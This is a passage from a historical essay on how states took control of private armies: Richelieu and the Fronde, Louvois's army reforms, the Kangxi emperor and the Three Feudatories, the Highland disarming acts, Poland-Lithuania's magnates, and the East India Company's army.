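These events gave Richelieu his reputation as the man who broke the French nobility. He helped create it by writing in his *Political Testament* that reducing the power of the great nobles had been one of his main aims. Gregory (2012), in *The End of Richelieu*, describes how recent historians instead see him as a nobleman of his time, who advanced his family through offices, patronage and marriages and worked hard to win allies among the great families. In 1641 he arranged his niece's marriage to the son of the prince of Condé.

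Gregory accepts much of this, but thinks that Richelieu chose too few allies. He relied on Condé and quarrelled with most of the other great nobles. After an heir was born in 1638, both sides expected the king to die soon and competed to control the regency that would follow. Pressure from Richelieu and Condé drove others to revolt, and the rebels did better than historians usually admit. The threat of rebellion won them large concessions in 1637. In 1641 rebels based at Sedan, helped by the Habsburgs of Spain and the Empire, beat the royal army at La Marfée and won further concessions. The king punished few of the rebels, and often pardoned those he did punish.

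The rebels' leader, the count of Soissons, died at La Marfée, and the next year Bouillon joined another plot and had to hand over Sedan to save his life. Still, fifteen years after the edict, an army had marched from a nobleman's fortress and beaten the king's army, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Richelieu had already disarmed the great nobles.

The king's army also depended on nobles. When France went to war with Spain in 1635, the crown commissioned noblemen to raise regiments and often paid them late. Colonels and captains covered wages and equipment with their own money and credit. In Germany, contractors such as Albrecht von Wallenstein raised whole armies as investments and expected a profit. The French crown avoided that system, a choice that *Richelieu's Army* (Parrott, 2001) calls the "rejection of entrepreneurship", but it still needed its officers' money. An officer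 who had paid his men himself had a claim on their loyalty that the king lacked.

Parrott argues that Richelieu expanded the war without reforming the army, and that the burden weakened his hold on France. He also thinks the army was much smaller than historians had assumed. According to a review in History in Focus, he estimates that no more than 70,000 to 80,000 French troops were on campaign at any time between 1635 and 1642. Historians had previously estimated the whole army at 100,000 to 120,000 men.

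### The Fronde, 1648 to 1653

Richelieu died in 1642 and Louis XIII a few months later, leaving a four-year-old heir, Louis XIV, whose mother, Anne of Austria, governed with Cardinal Mazarin. Gregory notes that several quiet years followed because Anne gave Condé and Gaston a share in the government. In 1648 judges in Paris began to resist new taxes, and the revolts that followed, known as the Fronde, lasted five years.

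At first the new prince of Condé, who had married Richelieu's niece, fought for the crown and blockaded Paris. Then he quarrelled with Mazarin, who arrested him in January 1650. Condé's friends raised troops in several provinces. In Poitou the young duke of La Rochefoucauld, whose father had brought the 1,500 gentlemen to La Rochelle, used his father's funeral to assemble the local gentry and marched off with them to fight for Condé. To raise these men he needed land, family and a reason for inviting people, which Richelieu could not take away by demolishing castles.

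Condé was freed in 1651 and began a larger rebellion that autumn. He had just become governor of Guyenne, in the south-west, which gave him Bordeaux as a base. Regiments that he and his relatives had commanded in the king's service left the army to join him. Spain sent money and troops. Mazarin, the king's chief minister, was in exile, but for a time he also had a private army. He hired several thousand German soldiers, gave them sashes in his own colour, green, and led them into France.

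The demolitions had some effect on this war. The royal army did not have to besiege dozens of small castles, as armies had done in the religious wars, and the rebels depended on a few large places. Some were towns such as Bordeaux and Paris, and others were frontier fortresses that the 1626 edict had exempted. The inland castle that caused the crown the most trouble was Montrond, which the Condé family had kept while it was allied with Richelieu. The crown demolished it only after it surrendered in September 1652, having held out for nearly a year.

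In July 1652 royal troops trapped Condé against the eastern wall of Paris. Gaston's daughter, the heiress who had never forgiven Richelieu for destroying Champigny, persuaded the city to let him in, and the cannon of the Bastille fired on the king's men. But Condé could not hold Paris for long, because he had quarrelled with most of his allies and was outmanoeuvred by Turenne, the king's best general and a former rebel. Condé left for the Spanish Netherlands that autumn, and Bordeaux surrendered in the summer of 1653.

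The Fronde showed that the edict had done little to limit the nobles' ability to raise men. Richelieu had demolished some of their fortifications but left them most of their command over troops. A prince could still build an army from his governorship, his regiments and his friends, and the king won partly because the princes could not agree with one another.

### Le Tellier and Louvois

Michel Le Tellier became secretary of state for war in 1643. His son, the marquis of Louvois, gradually took over the work in the 1660s and ran it until his death in 1691. The two men shifted control of the regiments to the king by keeping nobles as officers but making them depend on him for appointment, pay and promotion.

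The crown began with inspections because captains received money for each man in their companies. A captain could claim pay for men who did not exist and hire strangers to stand in the ranks on the day of the count. Officials called commissaires had inspected companies under Richelieu too, but Louvois backed them with harsher punishments and added inspectors general, who checked drill and equipment as well as numbers. The crown also paid more regularly after the war with Spain ended in 1659 and built up its own grain stores. Soldiers fed by the crown had less reason to follow a colonel out of the army, as Condé's men had done.

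Appointments mattered at least as much. Until his death in 1661, the duke of Épernon, a great nobleman, was colonel general of the infantry, which gave him the right to nominate officers throughout the foot regiments. Louis XIV then abolished the office and took over the nominations himself. Richelieu had done something similar in 1627, when he had the offices of admiral and constable (the head of the army) abolished. Louis also appointed provincial governors for three years at a time, so they had to keep his favour to stay in office.

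Officers had quarreled constantly over rank, because great nobles disliked taking orders from men of lower birth. In 1672 three marshals refused to serve under Turenne, and Louis banished them from court. Three years later the crown ruled that among generals of equal rank, the one appointed first would take precedence. In the late 1660s it had also created the rank of brigadier, which an experienced officer could reach without owning a regiment.

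Much of the old system survived. Nobles still bought the command of regiments and companies, and captains still spent their own money on recruits. *Power and Patronage in the French Army, 1620-1659* describes how seventeenth-century ministers gave commissions to men who were already their followers, and used these connections to make new institutions work. It also treats the standard study of Le Tellier, published by Louis André in 1906, as a restatement of nineteenth-century views. Some private loyalties now ran to the war minister instead of a prince, so the old picture of two efficient officials replacing such loyalties with rules is too simple. The change suited the king as long as he could dismiss the minister.

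The French army grew to a size no nobleman could match, whatever castles he owned. Weapons and Warfare gives official totals of 134,000 men for the war of 1667–1668, 279,000 for the Dutch War of the 1670s and 440,000 for the Nine Years' War, which began in 1688. Comparing these totals with musters of real units puts the true peak at a little over 350,000. Weapons and Warfare also estimates that the army of the Thirty Years' War had fewer than 125,000 men even with its garrisons, so real strength had at least nearly tripled.

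An army this large also needed thousands of officers, and nobles took most of the posts. A gentleman who wanted to lead soldiers could do so all his life, with pay and honour, as long as he served the king. These careers may have done more than the inspectors to end noble revolt. Gregory instead argues that France was calmer under Henry IV and Louis XIV because both kings balanced the great families against one another and spread their favours widely. The two explanations are hard to separate, because Louis had more favours to give in the army than anywhere else.

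In 1674 the chevalier de Rohan, from another branch of the family that had led the Huguenots, plotted to start a rising in Normandy with Dutch help. The government discovered the plot before anyone took up arms, and Louis had him beheaded. Rohan was a ruined courtier with no governorship or regiment, so his failure is little evidence of what a prince like Condé could have done by then. No prince attempted a revolt, and Condé, pardoned in 1659, spent his last campaigns leading Louis's armies.

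The duellist Bouteville's son was born a few months after his father's execution. He followed Condé through the Fronde and into Spanish service, and returned to France with him in 1659. Louis XIV made him a marshal in 1675, and in July 1690, as duke of Luxembourg, he commanded the French army that beat the Dutch and their allies at Fleurus.

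## Disarmament that failed or started wars: China, the Scottish Highlands and Poland, 1673 to 1795

Louis XIV took a generation to bring the French nobles' regiments under his control. In 1673 the Kangxi emperor of China tried to dissolve three private armies within a few months and set off a war that lasted eight years. British governments moved more slowly in the Scottish Highlands, but collecting weapons there twice did not prevent the rising of 1745. In Poland-Lithuania the nobles limited the king's army and kept their own soldiers, and by 1795 neighbouring states had taken all of the country's territory.

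### The three feudatories of southern China

The Manchus, a people from beyond the Great Wall, founded the Qing dynasty and conquered China with the help of Chinese generals who changed sides. One of these generals, Wu Sangui, opened the gates at Shanhai Pass to the Manchus in 1644. The dynasty later made him prince over Yunnan and Guizhou in the south-west. It gave Guangdong, on the south coast, to Shang Kexi, and Fujian, farther up the coast, to the Geng family. Historians call these territories the Three Feudatories.

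The princes ruled their territories almost independently. They controlled trade, pushed aside the Manchu officials whom the court appointed, and demanded subsidies in return for their loyalty, according to Samurai Archives. Wu had also seized the estates of a great family of the previous dynasty and traded tea for Mongolian horses, according to 5000yan's *Emperor Kangxi's Suppression of the Revolt of the Three Feudatories*. He could therefore mount and pay soldiers even if the court stopped sending money.

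By the usual count, Wu had 53 companies of about 200 hereditary soldiers each and another 12,000 men from the regular Chinese army, nearly 23,000 in all. Shang and Geng had about 10,000 each. 5000yan, a popular history site, puts the cost to the treasury at twenty million taels of silver a year, almost as much as the dynasty's land tax yielded in silver in 1661. Wages for 43,000 men would have come to only about a million taels. The larger figure must include grain, transport and other garrisons in the south, or it is greatly exaggerated.

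The emperor also wanted to stop the princes' sons from inheriting, according to EBSCO's *Rebellion of the Three Feudatories*, although it is unclear whether the dynasty originally meant the territories to be hereditary. In 1671 Geng Jimao died and his son Jingzhong took over Fujian. Shang fell ill the same year and handed control to his son Zhixin.

Shang asked in 1673 to retire to Liaodong, his homeland in the north-east, and to leave his son in charge of Guangdong. The emperor, who was nineteen, agreed to the retirement but abolished the feudatory. Wu and Geng then tested the court by asking to retire too. Samurai Archives explains that they took the court's enthusiastic reply as a sign that it wanted their lands. Most of the emperor's advisers wanted to leave Wu alone. By the traditional account, the emperor answered that Wu would rebel whether or not he lost his territory, so it was better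 to act first.

The terms were poor for men who still had armies. The princes were to move to Manchuria with their families and soldiers, and the court would find them land there. Wu's officers would have lost the farms, posts and businesses they had spent fourteen years acquiring in Yunnan. The Meiji government later gave Japan's lords a private income and took over their debts, but Wu's men were offered little more than the chance to start again in a cold, distant province. Once there, they would have had to trust an emperor who could punish them whenever he liked.

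The court also gave Wu time to prepare. It accepted his request in the late summer and sent officials to arrange the move, but it had not placed a strong army near Yunnan. In December Wu killed the provincial governor and rebelled. Within months he had taken Guizhou and most of Hunan, and Sichuan had joined him. He rebelled even though his eldest son, Wu Yingxiong, had been a hostage at court since 1648 and had married the emperor's aunt. The court put the son to death in May 1674.

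Although the emperor cancelled the orders against Shang and Geng as soon as he heard of the revolt, Geng still rebelled in the spring of 1674. The elderly Shang Kexi stayed loyal, but his son took Guangdong over to the rebels in 1676. Wang Fuchen, a general in the north-west, had also changed sides, which brought the rebellion within reach of the routes to Beijing. For a time the dynasty had lost or was fighting for most of the country south of the Yangtze.

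Wu stopped near the Yangtze instead of marching north, and his allies did not act together. Geng also had to fight Zheng Jing, the ruler of Taiwan, who had landed in Fujian as an ally but then began taking its towns. In 1676 Geng surrendered, and the emperor gave him back his title on condition that he fight the other rebels. Wang surrendered the same year and Shang Zhixin the next. Wu declared himself emperor in 1678 and died a few months later. His grandson held out in Yunnan's capital, Kunming, until December 1681, when he killed himself as three Qing armies closed in.

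Chinese soldiers won much of the war for the emperor. In 1680, Chinese generals retook Sichuan with the regular Chinese army while Manchu troops handled supplies. The emperor could therefore raise a force able to beat the princes, but this took years, and he began the quarrel before it was ready.

The emperor could have dealt with the princes one at a time. Shang was old, ill and willing to go, and had already begun packing up his household. If the emperor had settled Guangdong on generous terms and refused Wu's and Geng's requests, he would have removed one army from the south and seen how the others reacted. He did use pardons and restored titles to divide the rebels after 1674, but by then it was far harder.

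The emperor could also have waited for Wu to die. Wu was 61 in 1673 and died five years later, and his heir was living in Beijing, where the court could watch him. The emperor would have had a strong say in who succeeded Wu. But Wu's officers might have chosen another of his relatives, and the subsidies would have continued. The emperor's prediction that Wu would rebel anyway is impossible to test, because his order gave Wu the reason to do so.

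When a senior official asked the Kangxi emperor to execute the advisers who had supported the order, he refused and said that the decision had been his. He was less forgiving to the princes who surrendered. He forced Shang Zhixin to kill himself in 1680 and had Geng executed in 1682, so any prince who had suspected in 1673 that an emperor's promises would last only as long as the prince kept his army was right.

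### The Highland disarming act of 1716

The British government had a much stronger army than the Highland chiefs, but it could not tell what weapons their followers owned. Highlanders belonged to clans, groups who shared a name or a lord and followed a chief to war. Many clans had joined the rising of 1715 on behalf of the exiled Stuart family, whose supporters were called Jacobites. Parliament responded in 1716 with an act that, from 1 November, banned most people in the Highland counties from owning or carrying swords, guns, daggers and other weapons.

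The act promised owners payment for the weapons they handed in. George I sent General George Wade north in 1724 to see how the law had worked, and Wade found that these payments had ruined it. He wrote in *General Wade's Report on the Highlands* that the valuers appointed in each district priced weapons far above their real worth because the government was paying, and that people handed in almost nothing except broken arms. He had also heard that dealers brought "great Quantities of broken and useless Arms" from Holland to sell to the officials. The act included a fine for keeping weapons, but the Highlanders were too poor to pay it and nobody had ever collected it.

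Some loyal clans obeyed. Mackenzie, in *General George Wade and His Roads*, explains that part of Wade's task was to investigate a complaint that these clans were left defenceless against neighbours who had hidden their weapons. Chiefs who supported the government had more reason to comply than those who opposed it, so the law weakened the government's friends more than its enemies. The law also did nothing to stop new weapons from arriving. In 1719 a Spanish force landed at Eilean Donan castle in the west and gave the rebels guns, which Wade recognised by their locks when he travelled through the area.

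He estimated that the Highlands had 22,000 men able to fight. About 10,000 belonged to lords who supported the king, and most of the other 12,000 had taken part in rebellion. He put the disloyal clans' weapons at 5,000 or 6,000, which he called a moderate computation. These numbers rest on what people chose to tell him, and the loyal clans and their lords had an interest in making their enemies sound well armed.

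Better records were possible. Tiree Genealogy's *Arms of 1715* reproduces a house-by-house list from the island of Tiree that records who had rebelled and what weapons each man had. An old man named Donald McLean had sent in his sword, and John McCannell had only a dagger. An officer had taken a gun from Donald Morison and put it in a nearby castle. But several entries record only that a man had no arms, and a clerk could hardly have checked whether he had buried a musket.

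### Wade's collection of 1725

Wade proposed to drop the payments and call on the clans one at a time, with an army camped beside them. In his plan of April 1725 he asked for four battalions, fifty dragoons and six new companies of loyal Highlanders, about 300 men in all. Anyone who kept weapons after the day set for his clan would have to serve as a soldier overseas. Wade did not expect to find every gun, but he argued that weapons hidden underground would rust, and that garrisons in the middle of the Highlands would make it hard for a foreign power to distribute new ones.

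Wade began with the Mackenzies, followers of the exiled earl of Seaforth. They had shown in 1721 that they would fight, when 400 armed men forced back an official who had come with thirty soldiers to collect the earl's rents. Wade suggested forgiving them the rents they had since paid to the earl if they submitted. By 31 August 1725 he could report that they had given up their arms, according to The National Archives. In a letter that the Lochaber Archive Centre holds, he then told John Cameron of Lochiel to give up his clan's weapons as the Mackenzies had done, and to bring them to Fort William.

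According to Electric Scotland's *General History of the Highlands*, an envoy from the Jacobite chiefs told one of the exiled prince's agents that they had already decided to hand over some weapons, pretend that these were all they had, and hide the best. The prince had first advised them to submit but was then persuaded to call for resistance. Two of his noble supporters in Edinburgh thought this foolish because weapons were easier to replace than men.

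The total usually given for the 1725 collection is 2,685 weapons. Even if every one came from a disloyal clan, that would be about half of what Wade thought those clans had. If the envoy was telling the truth, it was also the worse half. Officials could not tell from a count of surrendered weapons how many remained. They would have needed a reliable figure from before the collection or the power to search houses afterwards, and they had neither.

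Wade spent most of his remaining years in Scotland building roads. His soldiers, who got double pay for the work, began between Fort William and Fort Augustus in 1725. By the mid-1730s they had built almost 250 miles of road and about forty stone bridges, for which parliament voted £22,730. Wade told George II that a road to Perth would be the most effective way to keep the Highlanders obedient. Parliament let the powers of the 1725 act lapse after seven years.

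### The rising of 1745

In the summer of 1745 Charles Edward Stuart, the exiled prince's son, landed in the western Highlands with a handful of companions. Lochiel's son Donald brought about 700 Camerons to join him. John O'Sullivan, one of the prince's officers, thought them good men but badly armed, and other Jacobites marched with scythe blades fixed to poles. The arms collections had probably reduced the number of usable weapons. The government's advantage lasted about a month, until the Jacobites defeated its army at Prestonpans, near Edinburgh, on 21 September and took its muskets. French ships later brought more.

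Five days before that battle, Andrew Fletcher, one of Scotland's most senior judges, wrote to the secretary of state in London to explain why he could not raise the loyal clans quickly. In the letter, printed in the National Archives' *Disarming Act*, he said the disloyal clans had hidden their weapons or bought new ones, while the loyal ones "have truely submitted" and had hardly any firearms. The law made this worse, because loyal Highlanders could bear arms only when the king ordered it, with weapons from his own stores, under a lord lieutenant and for a fixed number of days. Fletcher was still asking London for that order the day before the Jacobites took Edinburgh.

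Fletcher had a reason to blame the act, since ministers might otherwise have blamed him and his colleagues for losing the capital. But Wade had heard the same complaint 21 years earlier from people who had no such failure to excuse. The harm to the government was mainly delay, since loyal chiefs did eventually raise men. According to *Blades of Glory* (1995), these men provided the local opposition to the Jacobite clans.

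It was also hard to know who was loyal. Simon Fraser, Lord Lovat, wrote the memorial that persuaded George I to send Wade north. It described the dangers to the king's friends, and Lovat got command of one of the new companies. A law that disarmed only the king's enemies would have left him his weapons, but twenty years later his clan fought for the Stuarts, and the government beheaded him in 1747.

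The roads did not work as intended either. The government's general, Sir John Cope, avoided a fight at the mountain pass of Corrieyairack and took his army to Inverness, which left the way south open. Auer points out in *Clans in the Highlands, 1724* that the Jacobites then marched down Wade's roads.

### After Culloden

In February 1746 the duke of Cumberland, the king's son, offered mercy to ordinary Jacobites who gave up their weapons and went home. He destroyed the Jacobite army at Culloden on 16 April. By the end of that month, army clerks estimated, as many as 4,500 men had taken up the offer, about a third of all those the Jacobites had raised, according to JDB1745, a project on people involved in the rising. These men had seen their side retreat and then lose, while Wade had given Highlanders no comparable reason to hand over good swords in 1725.

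Parliament passed a much harsher disarming act that August. *An Act for the more effectual disarming the Highlands in Scotland*, reproduced by Electric Scotland, let officials summon people by name or by parish, with a notice on the church door, and search houses by day or night. If they found a weapon, they would treat the tenant as its owner unless he could show he had not known about it. Anyone who kept a weapon had to pay £15, and a man who failed to pay within a month could be sent to America as a soldier. Half of each fine went to the informer. People who gave up their weapons on time would not face prosecution for having kept them.

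These rules dealt with most of the faults Wade had found in the act of 1716. Valuers had once had a reason to accept bad weapons, but now neighbours could earn money by finding good ones. Loyal clans still had to disarm, and Millar's *Note on the Proclamation for Disarming of the Highlands in 1746* reports that they complained about losing weapons they had just used for the king. The act also banned Highland dress from August 1747 for all men and boys except soldiers. For a first offence, a man caught in a kilt went to prison for six months without bail, while a man caught with a sword could pay a fine.

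| Act | How officials got weapons | Penalty or reward | What the government did at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1716 | Owners sold them at prices set by local valuers | Payment; a fine that nobody collected | Built four barracks, most of them half empty |
| 1725 | Clans brought them in one after another, with troops nearby | Forced service overseas | Built roads and forts, raised Highland companies |
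| 1746 | Summons by name or parish, then searches | £15 fine or service in America; money for informers | Occupied the Highlands, seized rebels' estates, abolished chiefs' courts |

The last column makes it hard to credit the searches for the peace that followed. Until 1747 many chiefs and landowners held hereditary courts in which they judged and punished their own tenants. The title of the act that abolished these courts, as quoted by Glen Discovery, included "making satisfaction to the proprietors". Parliament paid about £152,000, of which the duke of Argyll received £21,000. Rebels who had lost their estates got nothing. After that, a tenant who ignored his chief's call to arms no longer had to face him as a judge.

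The government also built a huge new fortress, Fort George, near Inverness, and extended its roads to about 1,100 miles by 1784. Highlanders who wanted to carry a sword could join the army. The companies Wade had raised became a regiment in 1739, later known as the Black Watch, and its men carried basket-hilted swords as part of their dress, according to *Blades of Glory*. Lord Lovat's son, who had led the clan in 1745, raised a regiment for the king in 1757 and took it to Canada. Like Condé in France, he came to command, with the king's commission, the men his family had once led into rebellion.

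Collecting weapons probably made it slower to arm for another rising, but it seems to have mattered less than the defeat, the garrisons and the loss of the chiefs' power. The earlier collections are the closest thing to a test, because the government combined them with fewer other measures, and the disloyal clans still rose. The comparison is imperfect because Britain was allied with France for much of the quiet period after 1719 and at war with it in 1745, so Jacobites had more hope of foreign help then. Enforcement after 1746 was also patchy. At Killin in August 1749, a crowd freed two men whom soldiers had arrested for plundering in Highland dress.

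### Poland-Lithuania's private armies

The king of Poland-Lithuania had neither Kangxi's army nor Britain's money. The nobles elected him, and their parliament, the Sejm, voted the taxes. From 1562 a quarter of the income from the crown's lands was supposed to pay for a small permanent army on the southern frontier. But kings had leased most of those lands to nobles, the money came late, and the commanders often had to pay the soldiers themselves. Great landowners in the south and east, called magnates, also kept their own troops against Tatar raids and rebellious Cossacks. Jeremi Wiśniowiecki had perhaps 6,000 men in the 1640s, more than the king's permanent force there.

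Kings sometimes used one family against another. By the 1690s the Sapieha family dominated Lithuania, and the official Lithuanian army was mostly loyal to them. With the support of two successive kings, a group of rival families, including the Radziwiłłs and Ogińskis, raised the lesser nobles against the Sapiehas and won a civil war from 1697 to 1702. The Sapiehas lost their hold on Lithuania, but the crown did not gain an army. The winners kept their own soldiers, and the losers sought support from the king of Sweden, who was invading the country.

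The king who supported the winners, Augustus II, also ruled Saxony in Germany and brought Saxon soldiers with him. In November 1715 nobles angry at the taxes levied for these troops formed a league, the Tarnogród Confederation, and fought the Saxons for a year without a decisive battle. Peter I of Russia offered to mediate and sent an army. On 1 February 1717, with Russian troops close by, the Sejm approved the settlement without debate in a one-day session that became known as the Silent Sejm.

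The settlement sent the Saxon army home and limited the country's army to 24,000 men, 18,000 for Poland and 6,000 for Lithuania. The real number was lower, because the limit counted units of pay and officers drew several each. The Sejm finally provided regular taxes for the army, but it placed no limit on private troops. At their strongest, in the mid-eighteenth century, the Radziwiłł family had about 6,000 men, as many as the Lithuanian army had on paper. Most magnates kept far fewer, often a few hundred guards for their palaces and estates.

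The nobles feared the king most, so disarming him seemed a sensible precaution. Augustus had just used foreign soldiers to collect taxes the Sejm had not approved, and they feared the absolute rule he wanted. Russia, which gained most from a weak neighbour, became the protector of the arrangement. No one in Poland could now have disarmed the magnates, even with a better law than Britain's or a more patient plan than Kangxi's.

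Russia, Prussia and Austria took large parts of Poland in 1772. Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and all three divided the rest in 1795. The private armies were partly to blame, because the magnates had the money and men to defend the country and mostly used them for their own ends. But these armies, which could intimidate a local assembly, could do little to stop a great power. In 1764 Karol Radziwiłł used his troops to oppose the election of Stanisław Poniatowski as king. The Russian army defeated him and drove him abroad, and many of his men joined the Russian side or went home.

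The small royal army mattered more, and the Sejm's rules kept it small. Any one deputy could stop a session and cancel everything it had decided. Under Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only one Sejm passed any laws. Prussia had about a fifth of Poland's population but an army of 80,000 by 1740. Russia and Prussia paid deputies to use their veto and agreed with each other to preserve it, so foreign governments obstructed Poles who wanted a larger army.

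The order of events also counts against the private armies as the main cause, because they were shrinking by Poland's last decades. In 1784 Szczęsny Potocki, one of the richest magnates, gave the state a regiment of about 400 men with 24 cannon. The Sejm voted in 1788 to raise an army of 100,000, a target later cut to about 65,000 for lack of money, and a new constitution abolished the veto in 1791. The state was closer to a monopoly on force than it had ever been when, in 1792, Potocki and a few other magnates asked Catherine II of Russia to restore the old system, and she sent nearly 100,000 soldiers.

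Potocki could do that without his regiment because he had land and a following among nobles who disliked the new constitution, and a neighbouring ruler was looking for a reason to invade. The king gave up after two months of fighting, and Russia and Prussia made the second partition in 1793. An uprising under Tadeusz Kościuszko failed the next year. After the last partition, Russia, Prussia and Austria ruled the magnates' lands with their own standing armies.

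## The East India Company's army, 1757 to 1874

The largest private army in Poland had about 6,000 men. In 1822 the East India Company, a London trading firm, was paying for about 245,000 soldiers in India. Britain's army then had about 100,000 men, some of whom served in India and are counted in both totals. Parliament began to regulate the Company in 1773 and took over its army in 1858, without ever having to fight the Company.

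### How a trading company came to own an army

Elizabeth I chartered the Company on 31 December 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. Thomson records that a new charter in 1661 also let it build forts and make war or peace with any ruler who was not a Christian. Merchants argued that they needed soldiers to protect their ships and trading posts. Thomson suspects that the forts served mainly to keep competitors out, since the trading companies were selling cannon to the local people they claimed to fear.

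At first the Company had only a handful of guards at its warehouses. According to the National Army Museum, its forces began to grow in the 1740s, when Britain and France carried their rivalry into India. In June 1757 Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 men, two-thirds of them Indian soldiers known as sepoys. Several of the ruler's commanders had secretly agreed to change sides. At Buxar in 1764, around 7,000 Company troops beat nearly 40,000 opposing troops. The museum credits European training and weapons, but Peers, in *Between Mars and Mammon*, reports that several studies have found no clear British advantage in technology before the middle of the nineteenth century.

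Money probably mattered more. In August 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect Bengal's revenue. Bérubé (2020), in *The East India Company, British Fiscal-Militarism and Violence in India, 1765-1788*, treats this as the moment when a trading company took on the military duties of a territorial empire. The revenue also gave the Company the means to perform those duties, because Indian taxes paid for soldiers who conquered more land to tax.

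The Company regarded what it conquered as its own property. In 1761 British forces took Pondichéry, the main French settlement in India, and royal troops and ships did most of the fighting. The Company's governor at Madras demanded the town anyway. When the king's officers refused, he threatened to stop feeding their troops, and they gave in.

The Company's armies in Bengal, Madras and Bombay had a total of 154,500 men in 1805, according to figures in the encyclopedia article *Indian Army*. By Peers's counts, the total passed 240,000 only in the 1820s. Popular histories often say that the Company had 260,000 men in about 1803, twice as many as the British army, but that number is too high for the date.

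| Year | Soldiers | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1763 | 18,230 | The three armies |
| 1782 | 100,000 | Sepoys only, during wars with Mysore and the Marathas |
| 1796 | 70,000 | 57,000 Indian and 13,000 British troops, after a reorganisation |
| 1805 | 154,500 | The three armies |
| 1822 | 245,240 | 216,175 sepoys and 29,065 Europeans, including the king's regiments in India |
| 1833 | 223,476 | 187,067 sepoys and 36,409 Europeans, on the same basis |
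| 1857 | 350,538 | All troops, with local forces and nearly 39,000 military police |

These counts do not all cover the same men, so they show the army's general growth more reliably than the change between any two dates. The Company paid for the king's regiments in India as well as its own.

### The bailout and the Board of Control

Parliament first asked who owned the Company's conquests in 1766, when the Commons set up a committee of inquiry. Critics said that no subject could acquire sovereignty over territory except on behalf of the nation. The Company answered that it was only a tenant of the Mughal emperor, who had granted it the land for a yearly rent. Parliament left the question open but took a share of the money, requiring the Company to pay the government £400,000 a year from 1767.

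The Company could not keep up the payments. War with Mysore and a terrible famine in Bengal frightened investors, and by 1773 the Company needed a loan of £1.4 million from the government. Its directors still argued that government interference in their administration would violate their property rights, but their need for the loan weakened their position. Ministers replied that privileges like the Company's were not property in the full sense and had to give way to the good of the community.

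Parliament passed the Regulating Act the same year. It named Warren Hastings governor-general in Bengal, with four councillors who decided with him by majority. Madras and Bombay now needed their consent before starting most wars, and the directors had to show ministers the letters they received from India about military affairs. The government gained information and a little control over how the army was used, but the Company kept possession and command. The government's control was weak even over use, and in 1775 Bombay entered a war among the Marathas, the strongest power in western India, without asking Hastings and his council.

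The India Act of 1784 went much further by putting the Company under a Board of Control, six privy councillors appointed by the king. The Board supervised the Company's civil and military government but not its trade. The Board's orders went out in the Company's name, so Indian rulers and the Company's officers still received their instructions from the directors. Parliament also forbade the governor-general to start a war without authority from London unless an enemy attacked or was preparing to.

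After 1784, the Company still possessed its army, but ministers legally controlled how it was used. Command was divided, since ministers could overrule the directors' military orders but the directors still chose the young men who became the Company's officers.

Letters took about half a year to reach India. Despite the ban on wars of conquest, Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, made the largest conquests in the Company's history, taking Mysore and much Maratha territory before the directors recalled him. The army roughly doubled between 1796 and 1805.

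The Board had more success in starting wars. Sir John Hobhouse, its president when Britain invaded Afghanistan in 1839, later said that the war had been his decision and that the directors had nothing to do with it. Indian taxpayers paid for most of it.

The Company had to control its army too. In 1684 the commander of its troops at Bombay overthrew the governor after a pay cut, and in the 1770s army officers at Madras helped remove the governor there. Peers describes the rules that grew out of fear of such revolts. The commander-in-chief could issue orders only with the governor-general's approval, and he could not take over the government if the governor-general died, although he ranked second in it. The directors disliked letting one man hold both offices because they thought he would start more wars.

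### Sovereignty in 1813 and the buy-out of 1833

When Parliament renewed the Company's charter in 1813, it opened trade with India to other British merchants but left the Company its monopoly of trade with China. It also declared for the first time that the crown had "undoubted sovereignty" over the Company's territories. The Company went on governing them and kept its army, so the declaration changed its legal position more than its military power.

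Twenty years later Parliament ended the Company's trade but kept it on as the government of India. This was a serious threat to the shareholders. According to parliamentary committee figures cited by Peers, the Company lost between £150,000 and £500,000 a year on direct trade with India in the late 1820s, while its China trade earned about £1 million.

Parliament therefore bought out the shareholders. It guaranteed them a dividend of 10.5 per cent a year on the Company's £6 million of stock, or £630,000, charged to the revenues of India, and set aside £2 million of the Company's commercial assets as security. From 1874 the government could redeem the stock at £200 for every £100. Shareholders exchanged an uncertain trading profit for a fixed income. Japan's warriors later exchanged their stipends for bonds in a similar way, but on far worse terms.

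The 1833 buy-out left the army with the Company, but it probably did more than any earlier law to make the later transfer easy. The owners would now get the same dividend regardless of the army's size, its success in war or who owned it. They still had a say in appointments through the directors they elected, but Parliament reduced this in 1853 by giving the crown the right to name a third of the directors and opening civil service posts in India to competitive examination. It also renewed the Company's powers without a fixed term, so that a government could end them at any time.

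### Rebellion and transfer to the crown

In May 1857 sepoys of the Bengal army mutinied at Meerut, near Delhi, and the revolt spread across northern India. Most of Bengal's sepoy regiments joined it, while the Madras and Bombay armies stayed largely loyal. British troops took more than a year to defeat the rebels. In August 1858, before the fighting had ended, Parliament transferred the Company's territories, forces and other property to the crown. A secretary of state with a council replaced the Board of Control and the directors.

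In 1858 the Crown took possession of the Company's army, along with whatever power the Company still had to use and command it. The shareholders kept their stock and dividend, and Parliament did not have to offer them anything more.

The Company's European soldiers were less content. They had enlisted with the Company, and the government moved them into the queen's service without asking them or paying a new enlistment bounty. In 1859 men at several stations protested and refused duty. The authorities soon restored order but conceded the main point, offering a free discharge and passage home to anyone who did not want to serve the crown. So many accepted that the crown, though it got every gun and fort, lost a large number of trained men. A government taking over an AI firm would also risk losing skilled staff.

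The crown also increased the share of European soldiers in the army. Lord William Bentinck, governor-general from 1828 to 1835, had wanted one for every three sepoys, but the directors would not pay for them. Just before the rebellion, India had about 39,500 European troops. Official figures give 69,732 for 1862–63 and 73,174 for 1862, a discrepancy that a member of parliament asked about in 1908 (Hansard, 1908).

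The government redeemed the Company's stock under an act of 1873, and the Company ceased to exist on 1 June 1874. By then India's taxpayers had paid about £25 million in guaranteed dividends over forty years, and redeeming the stock cost another £12 million.

### Privateers, mercenaries and companies

Thomson treats the end of the Company's army as part of a wider change. For centuries European governments had licensed privateers, chartered companies with armies and let their subjects fight for foreign rulers. These practices gave governments military power they did not have to pay for, but also caused quarrels with other governments. In her view, the quarrels eventually ended the practices, because a state could not claim the sole right to authorise force within its borders and also deny responsibility when its subjects attacked people abroad.

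Privateers often drew complaints. During the Seven Years' War (1756–1763), some British privateers seized ships that British courts had just released. The Laboratorium's *A Few More Sovereignties* (2005), a review of Thomson's book, points out that privateers also tended to turn pirate when a war ended. Governments could hardly outlaw piracy everywhere while licensing privateers to do much the same thing.

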